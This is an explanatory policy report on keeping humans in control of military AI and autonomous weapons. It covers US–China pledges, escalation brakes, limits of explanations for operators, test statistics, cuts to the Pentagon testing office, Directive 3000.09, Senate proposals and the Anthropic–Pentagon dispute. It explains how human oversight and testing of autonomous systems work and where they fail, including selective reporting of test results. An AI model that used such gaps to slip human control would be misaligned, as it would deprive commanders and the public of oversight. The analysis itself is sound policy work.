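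### What leaders have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and members of the US Congress have tried to write one into law. The Lima statement covers the decision but not the software that detects an attack or lists possible responses, although both functions affect what a leader decides.

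Kimball, director of the US-based Arms Control Association, wrote in September 2026 that the principle of keeping a human in the loop was necessary but not enough. Governments had not agreed on definitions or means of accountability, and the nuclear powers had held no sustained talks about how to apply the principle.

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The word "major" is a serious limitation, because the fighting in the drone example begins with a patrol,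 not a major operation. By the time the operation is major, people may be approving retaliation for losses they don't understand.

At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

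### Brakes between states

Leaders could call each other to try to stop an escalation. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as a plan. It would cover serious incidents involving each country's AI models, so a clash between drones running simpler software might not count.

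A call that takes ten minutes to arrange can't prevent a shot fired after 35 seconds, but it might prevent the retaliation if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officers who speak every month are more likely to believe each other when one says that a drone was lost.

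An agreement on incidents could interrupt the loop earlier by removing one of its steps. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one for their navies in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters at sea. It required ships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. In the strait, a ban on tracking the other side's patrols with targeting radar would remove step 2, so Red's drone would have no radar to jam.

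The two sides could also tell each other how their drones respond to an approach, which would let them spot a dangerous combination of responses in advance. Commanders will be reluctant to share much, because an opponent who knows that Blue reacts at 10 km can safely fly at 11 km. They could still disclose how their drones respond to radar tracking or jamming without giving exact distances.

Keep-out distances directly give people more time to step in. The distance required is the closing speed multiplied by the time people need. Two drones closing at 200 m/s would have to stay 60 km apart to give officers five minutes, nearly half the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. Two patrol boats closing at 20 m/s would need only 6 km. Keep-out distances therefore suit slow vessels much better than aircraft, and long-range missiles make them less effective for both. They also require the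 parties to agree on where each side may patrol, which is often the subject of their dispute.

A rule that no machine may fire first would have stopped the escalation in the example at step 5. It would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, since a ship's gun that waited for the first hit would be useless. Waiting risks less with drones than with crewed aircraft, because the side that waits may lose a machine instead of a pilot.

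The rule still relies on the machine correctly detecting whether someone has fired. Suppose each drone mistakes a flare or a reflection for a shot once in 1,000 encounters. With ten encounters a day and two drones in each, about once every 50 days a drone would fire at an opponent that hadn't fired. Allowing return fire only after a drone has actually been hit would prevent most of these mistakes. Requiring a person's approval as well would prevent more, though the drone might be destroyed before the approval came.

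Kimball suggests that the nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Software can't reliably predict which actions those are, so a simple version would use a timer instead. It would hold all drones in an area for ten minutes after the first exchange of fire, except to shoot down incoming missiles. Only a senior officer could end the hold early. Each side could install this without waiting for the other, as trading firms did with their own pauses. An opponent who learned of the hold might use those ten minutes to attack, so the senior officer would have to be on duty and able to send orders to the drones.

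## What can transparency do when nobody has time to read an explanation?

Adults read about four words a second. A senior officer deciding whether to end a ten-minute hold on a drone fleet could read a 2,000-word account of the first exchange of fire and have more than a minute left. A ship's crew with five seconds to spare could read 20 words, and a vehicle's crew could read one word in the 0.4 seconds before a grenade hits.

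Most uses of transparency don't depend on anyone reading during the engagement, because different people need different information at different times.

| Who needs it | When | Time available | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | During an engagement | Seconds | Warnings about faulty sensors, a confidence figure, a reason they can check at a glance |
| Commander | Before deployment | Days to months | Test results from conditions like those ahead |
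| Investigator | After an engagement | Weeks to years | A log of what the sensors, the software and the people did |
| The public and other states | Over the long run | Years | Test reports, legal reviews and findings on accidents |

### What an operator can see in seconds

*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025), a paper on display design, recommends explanations that can be read in two to three seconds when people are under time pressure. That allows 8 to 12 words, enough for a message such as "Missile: fast, descending, no friendly reply".

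The same explanation would also have accurately described the RAF Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, and it would have made the battery's crew more confident in a wrong classification. The warning "Landing jets also match" is shorter and would have been more useful, but someone would first have had to discover that weakness in testing and put the warning on the screen.

A confidence figure takes even less time to read. It is useful if the software is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the contacts it scores at 90% are identified correctly. Calibration depends on what is in the sky as well as on the software. In the earlier Patriot example, only 69% of the alarms were real, because friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99.99% of the same software's alarms would be real. A screen that still showed 99.99% in combat would badly mislead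 the crew.

Warnings about faulty sensors are probably the best use of a few seconds. With an "IFF unreliable" warning, the watch team on the USS Gettysburg would have known to disregard the missing replies from friendly jets. The system can look for this fault by regularly challenging an aircraft the crew know is friendly. Several missed replies in a row are good grounds for a warning, though a single one may be chance. The check must also confirm that each reply is new and belongs to the right aircraft.

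### Do explanations improve decisions?

Recent experiments mostly find that explanations make people accept a machine's answer more often, without helping them notice when it is wrong.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment led from the US Army's research laboratory. In it, 320 people guessed whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but no style significantly changed their accuracy. This is probably because people with explanations also followed wrong predictions more often.

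The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The researchers started timing responses only after the whole text had appeared, so an operator would lose even more time than they measured.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the AI was right, explanations raised the share of people who accepted its advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI were right nine times in ten, these figures would mean about four more correct decisions in every 100. That would help in routine work, but a supervisor with a veto is there to catch the AI's errors, and explanations did not help people do that.

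In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 49.8% of answers right after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although they had become more confident. The study was small, with about 27 participants, judging from its statistics.

Explanations may also distract people from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that people looked at the explanation and spent less time on the shift plan they were deciding about. Professional knowledge doesn't necessarily stop people from being misled. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI, even though it explained its answers.

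Explanations do sometimes improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival in which explanations helped, and their own earlier work, in which people decided better when they could see how uncertain a prediction was. An explanation is most likely to help if checking it is quicker than solving the whole problem. For example, a large upward arrow beside the airliner's symbol could have shown the crew of the USS Vincennes at a glance that the plane was climbing.

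All of these experiments used civilian tasks, so they can't show how much an explanation would change an air defence crew's decisions. Time pressure would probably make things worse. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards.

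### What test results can tell a commander

The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment gave more weight to an adviser when told it was well tested. That is sensible, but a commander needs to know how many tests a system passed, and where.

A classifier's average accuracy can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose engineers test a classifier on 9,000 photographs of vehicles in summer and 1,000 in snow. It gets 99% of the summer photographs right and 89% of the snowy ones, for an average of 98%. A commander who relies on that average in a winter campaign will expect an error rate of 2%, but the actual rate will be 11%. If the engineers had no photographs of vehicles in snow, they couldn't have calculated the error rate for those conditions. An enemy will also try to create conditions that the engineers never tested, for example by covering vehicles or painting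 them differently.

Rare failures raise another problem, which is the number of trials. If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column of the table assumes 20 trials a day.

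| Trials without a failure | Claim they support | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Fails less than 10% of the time | 2 days |
| 300 | Less than 1% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | Less than 0.1% | 5 months |
| 30,000 | Less than 0.01% | 4 years |

Software with an error rate just under 1% could still have mistaken nearly 410 of the 41,000 coalition flights in 2003 for missiles. To show that it mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, engineers would need 30,000 trials without an error. A single error raises the number of trials needed by more than half, so showing a rate below 1% would take about 474 trials instead of 300.

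The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If engineers fly the same ten scenarios 30 times each, and the software always handles a given scenario the same way, the 300 results count as only ten trials, which can't rule out a failure rate of 25% even if all ten succeed.

Simulation can produce 30,000 trials overnight, but only of situations that someone thought to simulate. Engineers can use live trials to check whether the simulation's predictions hold in the real world. Strictly, each new software version needs its own trials. If a developer releases one version a month and runs 20 trials on each of 20 working days, the trials can't support a claimed failure rate below 0.75% for any version, unless engineers can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

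Commanders also need to see the failed test campaigns. A weapon that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing a 300-trial campaign without a failure. If the manufacturer can run the campaign ten times and report only the best result, the chance of a clean record rises to about 40%.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Manufacturers and the officers who run a weapons programme have reasons to want good results, so someone else should check the results. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam.

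In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports a claimed saving of $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a US missile defence project, had helped to trigger the decision.

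GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts at the testing office fell from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. Posts for land warfare, where autonomous weapons have the most trouble telling targets from civilians, recovered least, going from 19 to 4 and then to 5. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

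GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff said they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. A commander needs to know about a shortfall to set limits around it, for instance by keeping a weapon out of the snow.

Staff also worried that the armed forces might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier", to avoid some tests. According to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the testing office's list in February 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee wants to give the testing office the job of testing autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies, while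 the Pentagon seeks to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Reconstructing an engagement

Investigators have time to read, but they can only work with what the system recorded. To reconstruct an engagement they need a log of:

- the raw sensor data, as well as the tracks that the software made from them
- the software version, the mode and the limits in force
- every classification, with its score and the time
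- what each operator's screen showed, including missing or outdated information
- every order and message, and who sent it

A record of what the screen showed matters because a person's decision may have been reasonable given what they saw. On the Gettysburg, a log of the radio signals alone would make an operator look careless for missing replies from friendly aircraft that the screen never showed.

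The clocks also have to agree. In the earlier example of two drone patrols, Red's drone jammed Blue's radar two seconds after Blue's drone started tracking it. If Red's clock was three seconds behind, investigators comparing the two logs would conclude that Red had acted first.

Munitions usually destroy their onboard records when they explode. A camera producing 5 megabytes a second would generate 6 gigabytes in a 20-minute flight, which a cheap memory card could store but a weak radio link could not transmit. The drone could instead send one kilobyte a second, or 1.2 megabytes in total, summarizing its position, target score and mode. If jamming cuts the link, even this summary will lack the last seconds, which investigators need most. They may have to rely on the drone's settings, its last transmission and whatever they find at the scene.

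For a decision-support system, the log should record the file as the reviewer saw it, the score, the threshold in force, how long the file was open and which sources the reviewer consulted. After the strike on the school in Minab, such a log could have shown whether software proposed the site and what the person who approved it had checked. The log should include rejected proposals, since a reviewer who never rejects anything may be approving proposals without checking them. Someone outside the unit should keep a copy that nobody under investigation can edit.

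The records should also include near misses. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate committee's text would create a repository for them. Such records could also show how often crews correctly hold fire.

### Explaining a neural network afterwards

Engineers can usually reproduce a neural network's output by running the same software on the same input. They can then change the input to find out which parts of it affected the output. Suppose a network gave a truck carrying pipes a 93% score for "rocket launcher". If the score falls to 20% when engineers edit out the pipes, but stays the same when they edit out the driver's cab, the pipes probably caused the mistake.

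That may be enough to fix the weapon or warn other units, but it doesn't explain why the network classifies pipes as rockets. The answer may lie in thousands of training photographs and millions of numbers that training adjusted together. Engineers can also produce a heat map showing which parts of the image most affected the score. It might highlight the truck's roof without showing whether the network was responding to the shape of the pipes, their shadow or the way they were tied down.

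Asking a language model to explain the reason in plain English is riskier. Marusich and colleagues warn that these models can make an explanation more or less persuasive regardless of how confident they are in the prediction. A fluent account written after the event may not describe the calculation that led to the shot, so investigators should treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input.

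Courts may not need a full explanation of the network, because a commander's blame depends largely on what the commander knew and could have found out. If a test report had warned about trucks with long loads, the important question is whether the commander received it. If nobody had tested such trucks, investigators should ask who approved the weapon for a place where they are common.

### Legal reviews that few people see

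Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer might approve an autonomous weapon for use on the open sea but forbid it in harbours, and would need test results for both places to do so. A retrained network may need a new review because it can behave differently even if the hardware is unchanged.

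More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but by most counts no more than a couple of dozen are known to review weapons systematically. Some publish their procedures, but hardly any publish the reviews themselves, and the protocol doesn't require them to. The United States has not joined but has its own review policy. Targeting software may escape review if a state decides that a program that only proposes targets is not a weapon or a method of warfare.

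Secrecy matters more here because governments disagree about what the law requires. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that Austria and Pakistan regard human control and judgment as an implicit requirement of IHL, while the United States regards them as useful guidance. Austrian and US reviewers could therefore examine the same weapon and test results and reach opposite conclusions. If neither review is public, outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

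A published review would still be a government's judgement of its own weapon. But it would commit the government to stated conditions, and after an accident people could ask whether the unit had kept to them.

### What secrecy protects

The main argument against publishing any of this is that an enemy will use it. If Phalanx ignores contacts slower than 150 m/s, an enemy who knows the figure can attack with something slower. If a test report shows that a classifier fails in snow, the enemy can attack when it snows. Someone who obtains the network itself can try thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer until one works, without risking any vehicles.

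Cryptographers face a similar problem and design codes that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. That works because users can change a key in seconds. Commanders can change a speed threshold in much the same way, but a blind spot in a neural network may take months to fix, so it is reasonable to keep it secret until then.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Exact thresholds, network files and unrepaired weaknesses are dangerous to release. The number of trials, the types of terrain, the review procedure and who approved the weapon would help an enemy far less. A government can also publish a weakness after repairing it, or show the full results to legislators and auditors with security clearance.

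Secrecy also makes crews less likely to learn of faults found in testing. The Patriot case showed that this information doesn't always reach them. Operators and commanders need the full list of known faults, even if the government hides it from its enemies.

The Pentagon's testing office had long published unclassified annual reports, but on 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of them, according to POGO, an American watchdog group that has put copies online. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". Anyone who knew the address could still find the files on the same website on 17 August. Senator Warren's office points out in its letter that the law requires an unclassified version of each report.

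The security case for hiding the old reports is weak, because any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded them years ago. It is stronger for reports on new weapons, whose faults an enemy may not have discovered. The office could move sensitive details to a classified annex and still publish which weapons it had tested, how realistic the tests were and whether the weapons had passed.

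## What do governments require of their own forces and suppliers?

The U.S. Department of Defense publishes its policy on autonomous weapons in full, though it keeps many test results secret. The policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the armed forces and the rest of the department. It replaced a shorter 2012 version. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow, without placing major new limits on the weapons.

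### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a specific group of targets that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model don't. A drone that follows the truck its operator marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while the Harpy, which attacks any enemy radar it finds in its area, is autonomous.

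Missiles that find their target after launch are harder to classify. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. Suppose a missile takes five minutes to reach a ship that can travel at 15 m/s. The ship could be anywhere within 4.5 km of its last known position, an area of about 64 km². The chance that this area contains another vessel is about 0.6% if there is one other vessel per 10,000 km², and about 47% in a busy strait with one per 100 km². The directive gives no figure at which such a missile stops being semi-autonomous.

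The directive excludes cyber capabilities, where defences act within milliseconds, and systems that are not weapons. The second exclusion probably covers software that only proposes targets, such as Maven. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions cueing targets to an operator, but only as a function of a weapon system. The directive's requirements may therefore not apply when an analyst approves a house as a target in ten seconds.

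The 2023 definitions were still in use in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of a change.

### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define the phrase. It also requires engineers to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to see the system's status and must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

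The directive also requires weapons to be designed to complete their engagements within the time and area that their commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander gives a loitering munition 30 minutes, and in the last minute it detects a radar 6 km away. At 60 m/s it needs 100 seconds to get there, so it must break off or get more time from an operator. If jamming has cut the link, it must break off.

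This duty doesn't help if a bus stops beside the radar while the munition still has ten minutes left, because the attack would be within its limits. The standard of reliability is also vague. Tests and training must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as intended, and the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

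### The senior review and the waiver

Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before the armed forces can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

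In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps the weapon within its limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second review, they examine what testing has demonstrated. They must confirm, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

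A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. A developer that retrains a neural network every month would have to decide each time whether the change was substantial. A working group can advise, but only if the armed service or agency responsible for the weapon asks.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need if one of these officials requests it. The duties on human judgment, testing and the law of war still apply. The directive doesn't define urgency or specify when a waiver expires. The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers.

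Outsiders know little about how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The armed forces may have proposed few weapons that needed the review, or they may have kept the reviews secret.

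### The exemption for the fastest weapons

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers. Two further exemptions cover autonomous weapons that attack equipment under an operator's supervision:

- Weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very fast or in overwhelming numbers.
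- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

A destroyer's Phalanx gun and a Patriot battery protecting a base both fit the first of these. The weapons that give people the least time to intervene can therefore reach the armed forces without approval from the three senior officials, though they still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.

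Missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, but senior officials could review and approve the weapon itself months or years earlier, without delaying the crew. A better reason for the exemption is that navies have used such guns for decades against a narrow class of target. But armed forces had also used Patriot for years before 2003, and its criteria for recognising a missile were still broad enough to include a landing jet. A review of the risks to non-targets might have found that problem.

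The requirement that an operator supervise the weapon is also hardest to meet when there is least time. The directive defines supervision as the ability to intervene and end engagements before they cause unacceptable damage. A tank crew can't stop a single shot at a grenade that arrives in 0.4 seconds. They could switch the system off after one bad shot, so it might qualify for the exemption if the damage from that shot counts as acceptable. On a stricter reading, the fastest systems don't qualify and need the senior review.

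The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the attack to be time-critical. In the earlier example of two drone patrols in a disputed strait, Blue's drones could qualify if they fired only to protect each other and an operator could stop them. The case for skipping the review is weaker here, because losing a drone doesn't kill a crew and a mistaken shot could start a fight between two states.

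### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of this policy into law as part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon would then be unable to abandon the policy on its own. Arms Control Today reports that the proposal keeps the directive's phrase about human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It draws on several earlier bills, including Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

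The committee tried to make "appropriate" judgment more specific by listing what systems must include. How much each item helps depends on the time available.

| Requirement | Ship's gun, with seconds | Planned strike, with hours |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision | The operator can watch but may not understand a threat in time | A reviewer can examine each target |
| A way to intervene or terminate | More useful between attacks than during one | Staff can cancel the strike, and perhaps call off the weapon |
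| Fail-safe manual control | Leaves the crew to fire in time themselves | Staff can choose targets without the software |
| Monitoring data for operators | A short warning about a faulty sensor | The full file and its sources |
| Records of target selection | Useful to investigators afterwards | Also lets commanders check their reviewers |

Manual control needs particular care, because a gun that switched to it whenever a fault appeared could leave its crew only a few seconds to take over during an attack.

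The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it may apply to targeting software that the directive leaves out. Its incident repository would cover system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The text would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill, so it leaves a gap like the one in the Lima statement. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes two other bans, one on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, and one on lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. The strictness of the ban on lethal force depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

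Arms Control Today reports that the committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The committee sent its bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to the full Senate on 15 June. By mid-October the House had passed its own version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). That month, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final law, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

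On 8 December the two chambers each released a version of the bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they still disagreed on some points. The committee's rules were not yet law, and Congress could still change or drop them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the House version from that day, has a section on the availability of the testing office's annual reports, which the Pentagon had removed from its website in July. Another section covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons used against small drones.

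### The push for speed

While Congress debated these rules, the government was trying to field autonomous systems faster. In June 2026 Donald Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI more quickly, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). Around the start of July, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

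On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. It would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets the timetable for the command. Officials were to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

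Congress may well agree. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would allow a very similar command, according to the committee's summary. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would have some powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment.

A single command could improve safety by giving units the same training and spreading news of faults quickly. But the memo describes its mission as building uncrewed forces rapidly and at low cost, so it will have reasons to want good test results. Independent testers would be a useful check, but the Pentagon has cut their office by about half. The timetable also limits what tests can show. A weapon that began trials on the day of the memo and completed 20 a day without a failure would have completed about 6,100 by 1 October. That would support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 2,000, but not the rate of 1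 in 10,000 that an air defence system might need in crowded skies.

Hegseth also wants faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. In October, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, which aims to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

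The urgency is reasonable, since soldiers can die while a weapon that would have protected them awaits approval. But a supervised gun that defends a base against drones will usually be exempt from the senior review, so the ordinary approvals that Hegseth wants to shorten are the main check on it. If the base is near a town, someone still has to work out where the rounds will land and what else flies nearby.

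### When a supplier sets limits

Companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their products. Anthropic supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon but wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After talks failed in early 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts and stop other contractors from using the company's products in their work for the Pentagon.

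Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company requested the rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

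The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier that could change or withdraw a model during an operation might well endanger the people relying on it. But any company that updates its own models can influence them to some degree, including companies that accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon could reduce this risk with any supplier by testing each update and controlling when to install it.

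OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI announced that its technology could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language it published sets narrower limits. It allows all lawful uses, and bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language against domestic surveillance of Americans.

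The limit on weapons therefore depends heavily on Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by date. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each engagement, so a weapon could comply with it and still choose its own targets. OpenAI said the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when the two sides signed, even if the Pentagon later loosens them.

OpenAI also pointed to technical safeguards. It provides the models only through the cloud, keeps its own safety software running and involves staff with security clearance. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle for a drone that has to work under jamming, but much less of one for software that draws up a target list at a headquarters, where the connection is good and nobody needs an answer within half a second.

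### Who should decide?

The Pentagon argues that elected governments, which answer to voters and courts, should decide how to fight within the law. A spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operations. Commanders also need to know what they can rely on. If five suppliers each set their own limits, a headquarters could discover mid-campaign that one of its tools would not perform a lawful task.

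Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life, and that the law has not caught up. A company may know about weaknesses its customer has not discovered, and private firms are normally free to decline work.

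On weapons, Anthropic's argument about reliability is the stronger of the two. A manufacturer isn't making military policy when it warns that a part will fail under certain loads, and a buyer who punishes such warnings will probably receive fewer of them. But a warning about current models justifies a limit only until testing shows that they are reliable enough. A company has no special authority to decide whether a machine should ever choose human targets, which is a public question.

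Contracts are also a weak way to protect the public. When one supplier refuses, the government can turn to another, as it did here. Outsiders rarely see the terms, and a company may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. A law would apply to every supplier, including any replacement. Bloomberg Law links the Senate committee's proposed bans to the concerns Anthropic raised, so the dispute may have more effect through Congress than through any contract.

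The dispute matters little for the fastest weapons. Phalanx fired automatically long before language models existed, and a model that takes seconds to answer over a network would be useless against a missile six seconds away. The dispute matters more for target lists, surveillance and drones that search for hours, where governments usually have time to involve a person.

### Four other countries

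Britain's 2022 defence AI policy opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits people set beforehand, so a ship's gun that fires automatically can comply. The wording is close to the American position, though Britain has published less about who must approve a particular weapon.

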